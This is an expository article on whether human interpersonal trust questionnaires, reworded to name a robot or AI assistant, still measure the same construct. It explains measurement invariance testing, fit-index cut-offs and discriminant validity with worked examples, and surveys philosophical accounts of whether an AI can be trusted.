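# Do human interpersonal trust scales measure the same construct when the trustee is an AI?

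## How trust questionnaires written for people came to be used on AI

Psychologists often measure trust with questionnaires. Respondents read statements, called items, about someone they depend on, such as a manager, and choose a number to show how much they agree with each one. A set of items about one quality is a scale, or a subscale if it is part of a longer questionnaire. The underlying quality, which nobody can observe directly, is the construct. Several well-known trust scales come from research on people at work. Researchers who study trust in robots and artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow such a scale and change the noun, so that a statement about "top management" becomes a statement about "the robot" or "this AI assistant". They then interpret the scores as they would for a person, which is sound only if the reworded items still measure the same construct.

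### The security robot

In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 online participants a two-minute video of a robot guarding a checkpoint. The robot checked the badges of three men in turn. It let two through and refused the third, who looked confused and moved closer to scan his badge again. After a final warning, the robot fired a high-intensity strobe light at him. Participants then rated the robot on 17 items from a questionnaire about company managers, reworded to refer to the robot. Six items were about its ability, five about its benevolence ("The robot is very concerned about others' welfare") and six about its integrity ("I like the robot's values").

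When viewers of that video agree that they like the robot's values, it is hard to tell what they have in mind. They might be thinking of the robot's manners, the rules of the site, the judgement of whoever armed it, or nothing much, and the questionnaire produces a number in every case.

In support of the subscales Gallimore and colleagues reported Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of whether the items of a scale hang together: .95 for ability, .90 for benevolence and .76 for integrity. If all the items vary equally, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of them, r̄:

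$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Working backwards from the three alphas gives average correlations between items of roughly .76, .64 and .35. So people who agreed with one ability item usually agreed with the others, while the integrity items were less closely related. The formula for alpha doesn't take the content of the items into account. If every viewer had answered all 17 items from a single impression, such as whether the robot was right to fire, all three alphas could have been high even though the three scales measured the same opinion.

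In the study by Gallimore and colleagues, women rated the robot higher than men did on ability and benevolence, but the two groups did not differ significantly on integrity, with means of 4.18 and 3.99 on a seven-point scale. The researchers guessed that the video gave viewers too few signs of integrity to judge it. Both means are close to 4, the midpoint, which people with no opinion tend to choose. That fits the guess, though viewers who actually held moderate opinions would produce the same means. The researchers also wrote that it was "largely unclear" how ability, benevolence and integrity work when the trustee is a robot.

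Researchers have since extended the practice to chat assistants. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants rated an assistant built into an online platform on statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind" and "This AI assistant is honest". The alphas were again high, from .88 to .95. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated whether a chatbot "has integrity" and "has goodwill". These ratings counted toward a score for moral trust, which was separate from the score for trust in the chatbot's performance.

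### The model behind the items

The 17 items come from *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), a survey of production staff at a small plastics manufacturer in the American Midwest. Mayer and Davis had already adapted the items to a new trustee. They shortened a longer set used with veterinarians who delegated risky tasks to hospital staff, and changed the wording to fit top management.

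Because they had cut items, they checked that the subscales still measured different things. They used confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), which tests how well a structure stated in advance fits the data, to compare a model with one general factor against a model with four: ability, benevolence, integrity and trust itself. The four-factor model fitted better in both waves of the survey, with a comparative fit index (1 is the best possible value) of .96 against .88 in one wave and .94 against .89 in the other. The three trustworthiness subscales were still strongly correlated with one another, at .64 to .69 in the earlier wave and .73 to .78 in the later one. Employees who thought their managers competent mostly also thought them kind and principled, so it took a formal test to show that these were distinct beliefs. Gallimore and colleagues reported no such test for the robot.

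The theory predates the questionnaire. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) criticized earlier writers for confusing trust with its causes and results, and tried to separate the three. In their model, the trustor (the person trusting) has a general propensity to trust, which matters most when they know little about the trustee. Experience and reputation then shape the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, which together make up perceived trustworthiness. Propensity and these beliefs produce trust, the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", even if the trustor cannot monitor or control that party. The trustor acts if this willingness outweighs the risk in the situation, and the outcome then influences their beliefs about the trustee.

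The table sets the parts side by side. The quoted items are Mayer and Davis's.

| Part of the model | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | A stable tendency to trust people in general | "Most adults are competent at their jobs." |
| Ability | Belief that the trustee has the skills the task needs | "Top management is very capable of performing its job." |
| Benevolence | Belief that the trustee wants to do the trustor good, profit aside | "Top management is very concerned about my welfare." |
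| Integrity | Belief that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor accepts | "I like top management's values." |
| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to what the trustee does | Feeling comfortable about giving management a critical task unmonitored |
| Risk-taking | Behaviour that actually exposes the trustor | Letting an employee handle an important account |

For machines, the behaviour in the last row is usually called reliance, which means acting on what the system says or does. It is easy to confuse with trust. Gallimore and colleagues labelled one of their measures "reliance intentions", with items such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". Under the model, this measures trust, since nobody in the study relied on the robot for anything. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, think the model's clear division into parts is one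 reason automation researchers adopted it, though it was written for organisations. They match propensity and the three beliefs to self-report, trust to self-report or physiological signals, and risk-taking to observed behaviour. They also say that, of these parts, the three beliefs translate "least cleanly" to automation.

Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as involving a specific attachment to the trustor. Their example is a mentor who wants to help a protégé without being obliged to or rewarded for it. Mayer and Davis's item therefore refers to "my welfare". The robot version changed this to "others' welfare", which was sensible for people watching a video of strangers, but the item then measured a belief about the trustee's kindness in general instead of its regard for the respondent.

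Integrity requires that the trustee follow a set of principles and that the trustor find those principles acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a trustee can be consistently selfish. Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that predictability is not enough for trust as a whole. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, so people can predict his reaction but won't risk telling him anything.

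The whole model applies only to a trustee "who is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but on this account the farmer does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. An AI system could meet this condition or fail it. Since the condition depends on what the trustor perceives, engineering facts alone cannot settle the question, and two people answering the same questionnaire may differ on whether the AI acts with volition toward them.

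A second tradition divides trust by its basis. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that a colleague is competent and reliable, from affect-based trust, which rests on mutual care. He wrote six items for the first and five for the second and tested them on 194 managers and professionals, with alphas of .91 and .89. The affective items often use the word "we". One is "We have a sharing relationship", and another says that both colleagues would feel a loss if a transfer separated them. To agree with the second item about a chatbot, a respondent must attribute a feeling to it. The distinction is also contested for trust between people. A Psych Safety digest of the same title reports that a critical review and meta-analysis by Legood and colleagues (2023)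 concluded that researchers on affect-based trust should not use McAllister's definitions or scales, because they fail to capture the difference between the two bases.

### The version for automation

Engineers came to care about trust because pilots had left a faulty autopilot in charge and paper-mill operators had refused to use controllers that worked. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, wanted to explain both errors, and much of their interest was therefore in calibration, the match between how far someone trusts a system and how far it deserves trust. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. This differs slightly from the definition by Mayer and colleagues, who treat trust as a willingness, which is close to an intention. Lee and See place trust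 one step earlier, between beliefs about the system and the intention to use it. Reliance comes last and also depends on other factors. For example, an operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

Lee and See kept the three-part structure of the beliefs but changed the contents to performance, process and purpose, which they match to ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how it works, specifically whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

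They recast the beliefs because "automation lacks intentionality", while loyalty, benevolence and shared values all depend on a trustee's intentions. They address this by treating a machine as embodying the intentions of its designers. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) state in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that judgements of a technology's purpose are therefore a proxy for judgements of its designer.

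Ability and performance are close enough that little changes, but the other two pairs match less closely. A navigation program whose method suits city traffic does well on process without holding any principles. With purpose, the trustee itself changes. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* uses the item already mentioned, "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind". *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), which adapted its items from automation trust scales, uses "AI developers care about the well-being of users like me". A respondent can agree with one and reject the other. They may think the developers are decent people but the assistant is a program with nothing in mind, or find the assistant caring but suspect the company of wanting to keep users talking. A researcher who treats the two items as versions of one question will mix up opinions about the assistant with opinions about the company.

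### Two expectations about machines

How much this matters depends partly on how people think about machines. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues compare two rival expectations from the literature in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*.

According to the first, known as "computers are social actors", people treat computers much as they treat other people and ascribe personality and gender to them. Lee and See describe a typical finding that dominant users like software with messages such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users like "Perhaps you should do this". If so, a trust questionnaire written for people has a fair chance of working for computers too.

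The rival view, the unique-agent hypothesis, is that people judge machines by a schema, or ready-made set of expectations, that they do not apply to humans. One candidate is the perfect automation schema, the belief that automated systems hardly ever fail. Some people with this schema also believe that a system that makes one mistake is no good. Alarcon and colleagues used this idea to predict how participants would rate a human or robot partner in a money game. Before anything went wrong, participants should rate the robot higher on ability and the human higher on benevolence and integrity. To test this, the researchers gave both groups the same 17 items, which referred to the partner as "the runner", the partner's role in the game.

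An experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000), which Lee and See review, gives the separate-schema view some support. Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Only when they believed the other party was human did their decision to hand over control depend on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others. Lee and See interpret this as a lack of symmetry, because a controller, unlike a person, cannot trust the operator in return.

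Neither expectation is directly about questionnaires, though. People may be polite to a computer and still deny that it has values when a survey prompts them to think about it. And a separate schema might only shift the scores, giving machines higher ones for ability and lower ones for benevolence, without changing what the words mean. In fact, the predictions Alarcon and colleagues drew require the words to keep their meaning, because saying that people find a robot less benevolent than a human compares two amounts of the same thing.

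The question is whether the construct stays the same when an item names an AI instead of a person. A respondent might mark 5 for both "I like my manager's values" and "I like the AI's values". The two marks are comparable only if the same strength of belief leads to the same answer for both trustees, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. The marks are not comparable if the second is about the developers, or if the respondent thought the question made no sense for an AI (the problem of item applicability) but answered anyway. Mayer and Davis had evidence that the items work for managers, and Gallimore and colleagues had some weaker evidence that the items are internally consistent for a robot. More evidence of both kinds would not show that a 5 means the same thing for both trustees.

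## What it takes to show that a scale measures the same construct

To decide when a 5 for a manager and a 5 for an AI are comparable, researchers need a model of how a belief becomes an answer. The standard one is a straight line with some noise around it:

$$y = \nu + \lambda\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here y is a respondent's answer to one item. The factor, η (eta), stands for the construct, such as how benevolent the respondent believes the trustee to be. The intercept, ν (nu), is the expected answer when the factor is at zero. Researchers choose where to put zero, often at the average for one group, so it does not mean "no benevolence". The loading, λ (lambda), is how many points the answer rises when the factor rises by one unit. The error, ε (epsilon), covers whatever else affects the answer, such as a misreading or a quirk of wording that the other items lack.

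Every item has its own intercept and loading. Most people would agree that a decent colleague won't deliberately hurt them, so an item about that has a high intercept. An item about going to great trouble on their behalf has a lower one. Over many respondents the errors average out, and the mean answer to an item is

$$\mu = \nu + \lambda\,\alpha$$

where α (alpha, no relation to Cronbach's) is the mean of the factor. A researcher who compares mean answers for a human and an AI wants to know whether α differs. The means also depend on ν and λ, though, and a difference between two means could come from any of the three.

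Measurement invariance requires ν and λ to be the same for both trustees, so the trustee can affect the answer only through the belief. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that this doesn't require equal scores. People may rate an AI far less benevolent than a human on a perfectly invariant scale, and the invariance is a reason to think the gap reflects a difference in what they believe about the two.

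### Four levels of invariance

The usual test is multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit one model to the ratings of the human and the AI at the same time. They first let the model's parameters differ between the two trustees, then require more of them to be equal at each step. They stop if a step makes the fit much worse.

| Level | What must be equal for both trustees | What researchers may then compare |
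|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Factor means |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Factor means, and averages of raw answers on ordered categories |

A scale fails at the configural level if an item means something entirely different in one of the groups. *Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* gives the example of "fussy", which means picky in British English and easily upset in American English. A trust scale would have a similar problem if respondents took "honest" to mean "accurate" when the trustee was an AI. The honesty item would then load on the ability factor for the AI and on the integrity factor for a person.

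With metric invariance, a researcher can test, for example, whether one more unit of perceived benevolence goes with the same increase in reliance for both trustees. To say that people find one trustee more benevolent than the other, the researcher also needs scalar invariance.

Most applied studies do not test for strict invariance because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, it does not directly affect factor means. But Gallimore and colleagues, like many others, compared averages of raw answers rather than factor means. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show that when answers are ordered categories, as on an agreement scale, strict invariance is enough to justify comparing such averages but scalar invariance is not.

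### What unequal intercepts and loadings do to a score

Take five benevolence items, all with loadings of 1. Respondents believe a human adviser and an AI adviser to be equally benevolent, so the factor mean is the same for both, and we can set it to zero. All five intercepts are 4.5 for the human. For the AI three are also 4.5, but two are 3.5, perhaps because those items mention concern or caring and people hesitate to use such words about software. The scale mean is 4.5 for the human. For the AI it is

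$$\frac{3 \times 4.5 + 2 \times 3.5}{5} = 4.1$$

The AI scores 0.4 lower with no difference in belief. If 100 people rate each adviser and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.4 gives a t value of about 2.8, which most journals would accept as significant.

Cronbach's alpha would not reveal the bias, because taking one point off everybody's answer to an item leaves the correlations between items unchanged. A factor analysis of the correlations, run separately for each trustee, would miss it for the same reason. The bias can also hide a real difference. If people found the AI 0.4 points more benevolent, the two scores would be equal.

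Unequal loadings distort comparisons when beliefs change. Suppose the loadings are 1 for the human and 0.5 for the AI, and that an apology after a mistake raises perceived benevolence by one unit in both cases. The human's score rises by 1 and the AI's by 0.5. A researcher who compared only the scores would wrongly report that apologies work half as well for AI.

Unequal loadings also mean that adding a constant cannot correct the gap between trustees, because the gap changes with the factor level. Suppose both intercepts are 4 and the loadings are 1 for the human and 0.5 for the AI. At a factor level of 2, the expected scores are 6 for the human and 5 for the AI. At a level of −2, they are 2 and 3, so the AI scores higher, even though beliefs about the two trustees are identical at each level.

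### How much misfit is too much

Adding equality constraints can never improve a model's fit, so researchers need a rule for how much worse a fit they will accept. The oldest rule uses chi-square (χ²), which measures how far the data depart from what the model implies. If χ² rises significantly when the loadings or intercepts must be equal, invariance fails. But χ² grows with sample size, so in a large survey even trivial departures count as failures.

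Most researchers therefore look at indices that depend less on sample size, above all the comparative fit index (CFI):

$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_B - df_B}$$

M is the researcher's model, B is a baseline model in which the items are unrelated to one another, and df stands for degrees of freedom, which increase with each equality constraint the researcher adds. A second index, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), measures misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is best.

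The most popular cut-offs come from simulations in Chen's (2007) *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* gives them for samples above 300. Loadings count as unequal if the CFI changes by more than .01 and either the RMSEA changes by more than .015 or the standardised root mean square residual by more than .03. For intercepts, the CFI threshold is also .01.

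These cut-offs are less reliable than they look. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008) used simulations in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* to derive a cut-off of .002 for the change in CFI. A scale whose CFI falls from .960 to .955 would fail that test but pass the more familiar one. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that no single value works well across models and datasets, and proposes simulating a separate cut-off for each study. Researchers also derived the familiar values from continuous data. According to *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, such values often work poorly with ordinal answers, the kind that trust questionnaires produce.

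Chen also found that the indices change less when the groups differ in size. A study with 400 ratings of an AI and 100 of a human is therefore more likely to pass than one with 250 of each, even if the items behave the same way in both studies.

When the full test fails, researchers commonly fall back on partial invariance. They find the items responsible, let those items' intercepts or loadings differ, and keep the rest equal. In the example above, freeing the two low intercepts would leave three items for the comparison, and the estimated difference in perceived benevolence would correctly be zero. An often-cited minimum is two invariant items per factor. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found partial invariance insufficient, while later simulations found it adequate under various conditions.

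Suppose people do find the AI less benevolent than the human, by one full unit, but three of the five items have intercepts one point *higher* for the AI. The item means are then 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 3.5, as before. Researchers cannot use the data to tell this case from the original one, in which the belief was equal and two items were biased, and no simulation removes this difficulty. They normally prefer the account with the fewest biased items, and would conclude here that the belief does not differ. That conclusion may be wrong, because the three items on which the trustees tie might be about doing no harm, where an AI does well simply because people ascribe no malice to it, and the other two might measure goodwill. Researchers have to read the items to decide between the two accounts.

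### Different raters or the same raters

The standard test assumes that different people rate each trustee. Random assignment doesn't make a scale invariant, but it does make the two groups of people alike on average, so any systematic difference in intercepts or loadings must come from the trustee. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues count experimental conditions among the comparisons that require invariance. Two of the experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) illustrate why. Some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of picture puzzle, while others watched an irrelevant one. Invariance between these randomised groups failed badly, because the trained group's scores reflected knowledge of the rules as well as intelligence, and they did better on the puzzles than their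 intelligence would predict.

With two groups there is also a simpler model, which Leitgöb and colleagues describe under the name "multiple indicators, multiple causes" (MIMIC). Let x be 0 for people who rate the human and 1 for people who rate the AI:

$$y = \nu + \lambda\,\eta + \beta x + \varepsilon, \qquad \eta = \gamma x + \zeta$$

The coefficient γ is the difference in belief between the trustees, and β is the trustee's effect on an item that does not go through the belief. The term ζ is the variation in belief that the trustee doesn't explain. In the worked example, γ is 0, and β is −1 for two items and 0 for the rest. The model needs fewer respondents than the multiple-group test, but its basic form assumes equal loadings, so it can't detect a metric failure.

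If the same people rate both trustees, the two sets of answers are not independent, so the researcher analyses them as one group rather than two. The model has ten variables, five answers about the human and five about the AI, and a separate factor for each trustee. The two factors may correlate, and so may the errors of matching items. For example, a respondent who dislikes the word "welfare" will mark that item low for both trustees, which would distort the estimated relation between the factors if the model had no correlated errors. The test otherwise follows the same steps, with equalities set between the human items and the AI items. Leitgöb and colleagues note that researchers who question the same people at several times sometimes add equal error covariances as a level beyond strict invariance.

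Having the same people rate both trustees requires fewer participants, and the correlation between the factors indicates whether people who think well of the human also think well of the AI. The drawback is that respondents expect the comparison. Someone who has just agreed that a colleague cares about them may rate the AI lower than they otherwise would, to show that they consider it a different kind of thing.

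Research outside trust gives some idea of what to expect when the respondents stay the same but the thing they describe changes. *Development and Validation of a Scale to Measure Controlling Behaviors* compared two parallel versions of a questionnaire on teenage relationships, one about suffering controlling behaviour and one about engaging in it. Once one item's loading was allowed to differ between the versions, the other loadings and the intercepts could be treated as equal. *Measure of Emotional Episodes with Music (MEEM)* compared ratings of different short descriptions of musical experiences. All five constructs passed the configural test and three passed the metric test, but none passed the scalar test. The researchers had expected the scalar failure because they thought the descriptions themselves would shift the intercepts. If so, differences in average ratings do not reflect the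 construct alone, and ranking the descriptions by those averages is unsafe. This problem may be worse for trust scales, because a human and an AI presumably differ more than two musical experiences do.

What an invariance result for an AI scale shows therefore depends on what was compared. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* reports that a scale for rating systems worked equivalently in two tasks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* with Chinese and American respondents, so the natural comparison is between nations. Both comparisons are useful for evaluating an AI scale, but neither includes a human trustee.

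### Two constructs that pass as one

Now suppose that all five intercepts are one point lower for the AI because respondents feel awkward about crediting software with kindness. Every item mean falls by one point. A one-unit drop in perceived benevolence would have produced identical data, so the researcher will conclude that the scale is perfectly invariant and that respondents see the AI as less benevolent. The same problem arises with loadings. If they are all 0.5 for the AI, as in the apology example, the data look the same as if respondents' beliefs varied less. The test compares items with one another, so it cannot detect a distortion that affects them all equally.

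Chen found that when the bias ran in the same direction for every affected item, the change in fit did not increase steadily with the number of biased items. This may be because, as more items shift together, the shift looks less like bias and more like a real difference. That is a serious weakness in using changes in fit to detect bias when the trustee is an AI, since a general reluctance to ascribe motives to a machine could plausibly affect a whole benevolence subscale.

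In 2022, John Protzko examined whether a measurement invariance test would detect that two groups were answering about completely different things. About half of 1,500 people answered questions about the meaning of life, and the others answered matching questions about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. Protzko treated the two sets as one scale, found that invariance held, and concluded that passing the test doesn't show that a scale measures the same thing in both groups. This is a concern for trust scales adapted by replacing "top management" with "the robot", because the procedure is similar.

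*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* disputes this, finding invariance "severely violated" for the same pair of questionnaires. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of criterion. In Protzko's data, the CFI was .983 at the configural level, .981 with equal loadings and .977 with equal intercepts, so both steps pass comfortably by the .01 rule. But both fail the chi-square test, because chi-square rose by 29.7 and then by 57.5, with eight equality constraints added each time, and both increases are highly significant. The CFI fell sharply only at the strict level, to .922.

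This can happen because the CFI divides a model's misfit by the misfit of a baseline model. The items correlated so strongly that the baseline model had a χ² of about 12,200, so the tested model's χ² would have had to rise by about 130 points in a single step for the CFI to fall by .01. Trust subscales with alphas above .9 also have strongly correlated items, so a large trust study could easily pass for the same reason. Protzko's conclusion is too sweeping, because a stricter test did detect the nonsense. But a researcher who stopped at the scalar level and relied on the CFI, as is ordinary practice, would have missed it.

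An orderly factor structure also does not prove that respondents found the questions meaningful. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* replicated an earlier finding that people answer nonsense items in a structured, consistent way. In one of its two studies, 12.7 per cent of respondents said they had attached no interpretation to the nonsense word "gavagai", and their answers produced the apparent two-factor structure of the whole dataset.

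### Evidence from outside the items

Item responses alone can't show that a scale measures the same construct, so researchers also need to know how the factor relates to other things. If "benevolence" is the same construct for a manager and an AI, it should have the same causes, such as seeing the trustee help someone against its own interests. It should also correlate with the same traits and attitudes and predict reliance in a similar way. If ratings of an AI's benevolence rose and fell with people's opinion of the company that made it, and hardly changed with anything the AI did, the scale would be measuring their opinion of the company, even if the loadings for managers and AIs were equal to two decimal places.

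The relations among the subscales are also part of this evidence. Discriminant validity means that two subscales measure different things. Raw correlations can make subscales look more distinct than they are, because measurement error lowers the correlations. If we take the alphas for the robot's benevolence and integrity as reliabilities, the two subscales would correlate at only √(.90 × .76), or about .83, even if they measured exactly the same thing. A raw correlation of .8 could therefore mean that benevolence and integrity were almost indistinguishable.

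Confirmatory factor analysis removes this effect by estimating the correlation between the factors themselves. Researchers can then check whether a model with separate factors fits better than a model with one, as Mayer and Davis did for managers. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) bases its definition of discriminant validity on the correlation that remains after accounting for measurement error. Researchers can therefore test discriminant validity directly by checking whether the confidence interval for the factor correlation lies entirely below a cutoff near 1.

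A popular alternative, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, uses the average variance extracted (AVE), the average share of the items' variance that their factor explains. The square root of each factor's AVE should exceed the correlation between the factors. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) applied it to a trust scale for AI on which benevolence and integrity correlated at .966. The square roots were .814 and .899, so the researchers merged the two factors.

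Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, object that the criterion uses an inappropriate comparison standard. Noisy items lower the AVE but not the factor correlation, so two distinct constructs can fail the criterion just because their items are noisy. At a factor correlation of .966, though, the choice of criterion hardly matters.

Checking a scale against related constructs already assumes that its scores are comparable, as Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. In the apology example, loadings of 0.5 make the AI's scores respond half as strongly to the same cause. A researcher who compared the two effects would conclude that the constructs behave differently, when only the loadings do. Evidence from external relations therefore cannot replace evidence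 of measurement invariance, or vice versa.

### Whether full invariance is too much to ask

A failed test is also ambiguous, because a difference in wording can cause it. If Gallimore and colleagues had compared ratings of their robot with Mayer and Davis's ratings of managers, a different intercept for the welfare item could have come from the trustee or from the change of "my" to "others'". To isolate the effect of the trustee, the items must be identical except for the trustee's name.

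Ratings near either end of the answer scale can also distort loadings. If respondents rate an AI's ability 6.5 out of 7 on average, that average can rise by only half a point, even if their opinions improve a lot. The loading then looks smaller for the AI than for a human whose ratings average about 4, even though "capable" means the same thing in both cases. The same can happen at the bottom of the scale if most respondents strongly disagree that an AI cares about them.

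In *Against the Mainstream*, Christian Welzel and colleagues criticise invariance tests in general. They argue, with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration, that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact of groups having different means on closed-ended scales. If they are right, a researcher who finds non-invariance between a well-liked trustee and a disliked one may have learned only that their mean scores differ. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring invariance can considerably distort substantive conclusions, and that abandoning the tests would deprive comparative researchers of a tool that has served them well.

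Both can be right about particular cases. A bounded scale can produce unequal loadings, so anyone who finds them should check how the answers are distributed before drawing conclusions about meaning. In the five-item example, however, the two low intercepts produced a false difference even though the answers were nowhere near either end of the scale.

A milder complaint is that exact equality is unrealistic to require. Leitgöb and colleagues say that survey data rarely support full invariance, and they review less strict methods. In Bayesian approximate invariance, the researcher assumes that differences between groups are small and centred on zero. For example, if the assumed variance of a difference in loadings is .01, about 95 per cent of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. The alignment method allows a few large differences as long as most parameters are nearly equal. The Bayesian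 method works best with many groups whose small deviations cancel out, and Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when deviations are large or systematic.

How much non-invariance matters in practice depends on the comparison. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed ratings of scientists by 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, made on a 12-item, four-factor questionnaire. Loadings were invariant across countries, but intercepts were not. Alignment produced an acceptable solution for only two of the factors, benevolence and openness. Ranking the countries by their aligned scores on those two factors moved 62 of the 68 from their original positions, by a median of three places and at most 15. But the overall order barely changed, with a rank correlation of .971.

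Most of the change in the ranking came from dropping half the items, and correcting for unequal intercepts added little. In the comparison table, the two-factor score without alignment differs from the original ranking just as much as the aligned score does, with 62 changed places and a correlation of .971. The aligned and unaligned two-factor scores correlate at .995, with a median change of one place. A link between populist attitudes and distrust of scientists, which was significant in the original study, did not reappear with the aligned scores, but there too the two-factor scores with and without alignment did not differ significantly.

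Measurement errors matter more when comparing a human with an AI than when ranking 68 countries. The comparison has only two trustees and usually one number of interest, the difference between their means, so errors can't cancel out across many groups. Any bias is also likely to run in one direction, since items that mention caring or values tend to be awkward to answer about a machine but never about a person. And the true difference may be no larger than the spurious 0.4 that two shifted intercepts produced.

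## Whether benevolence and integrity can be asked about an AI

A respondent who finds it odd to say that a machine cares about people might mark that one item a point too low and answer the rest normally. Researchers can model a bias like that. But the respondent might also think that the question has no sensible answer for a machine, and then the number on the form has no belief behind it. The argument that benevolence and integrity items misfire in this second way has three steps:

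1. Benevolence and integrity items are about goodwill and principles.
2. An AI has neither.
3. So the answers measure something else when the trustee is an AI.

Ability items escape the argument because, as Kohn and colleagues note, humans and automation both possess ability.

### What the items are about

The first step fits some items better than others. *Old Wine in New Bottles* (Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert, 2024) lists the standard interpersonal items with "the agent" in place of the manager. "My needs and desires are very important to the agent" is plainly about goodwill, and "The agent has a strong sense of justice" is plainly about principles. But another integrity item, which is reverse-scored, is that the agent's actions and behaviours are not very consistent, and a respondent could judge that from a log of what the system did. "Sound principles seem to guide the agent's behavior"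 falls in between, because a rule written by a programmer can guide a machine that has no view on whether the rule is sound.

The benevolence items are mixed as well. Take someone who is certain that an AI has no mind and who answers all five literally on a seven-point scale. They strongly disagree that the AI is concerned about their welfare, that their needs are important to it, that it looks out for what matters to them and that it will go out of its way to help. That makes four 1s. But they strongly agree that it "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me", because in their view it does nothing knowingly. Their mean is

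$$\frac{1+1+1+1+7}{5} = 2.2$$

An employee who thinks the boss is rather selfish might answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, which also averages 2.2. The employee has a low opinion of the boss's goodwill, while the other respondent has ruled out both goodwill and ill will. This difference is visible in the separate answers but not in the mean. If enough respondents ruled out both when the trustee is an AI, the item about hurting would correlate weakly or even negatively with the other four.

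### Whether an AI has goodwill or principles

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance using the example of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. On her account, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which is why a breach of trust feels like betrayal. Katherine Hawley later defined trust in terms of commitment instead of goodwill. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have committed to it and relying on them to keep that commitment. A patient can trust a brusque surgeon in this sense without believing that the surgeon likes them.

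Baier's condition is close to benevolence, and Hawley's is close to the integrity item about whether someone will stick to their word. According to the review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), many philosophers conclude from such accounts that an AI lacks the motives that trust requires. On this view, people can rely on an AI as they rely on a chair, but cannot strictly speaking trust it.

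*(E)-Trust and Its Function*, a 2023 article, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what trust is for. It argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another, but only if the trustee responds to being trusted. Animals and institutions might respond in that way, according to the article, but narrow AI systems, which are built for a limited range of tasks, cannot. Because the claim is limited to narrow systems, its application to chat assistants is open to argument. An assistant that becomes more careful when a user mentions depending on its answer at least appears to respond to trust, and a sceptic would have to explain why this doesn't count as responding.

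*Caveat usor* (2023) agrees with the sceptics that some forms of trust require a moral status, or feelings and motives, that current AI systems lack. But it treats trust as a cluster of related attitudes, and one of these, C. Thi Nguyen's idea of an unquestioning attitude, can be directed at a machine. Ken Boyd, in the Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* (2024), repeats Nguyen's example of a climber who trusts a rope. The climber has stopped wondering whether the rope will hold, without thinking that it means well.

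Boyd doubts that chatbots are much like ropes, because people consult them precisely when they don't know what the answer will be. Boyd suggests instead that people might trust a chatbot because it has no intentions at all. Someone who thinks this way would rate the chatbot low on benevolence but high on trust, because it has no motives, good or bad. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, perceived benevolence raises trust.

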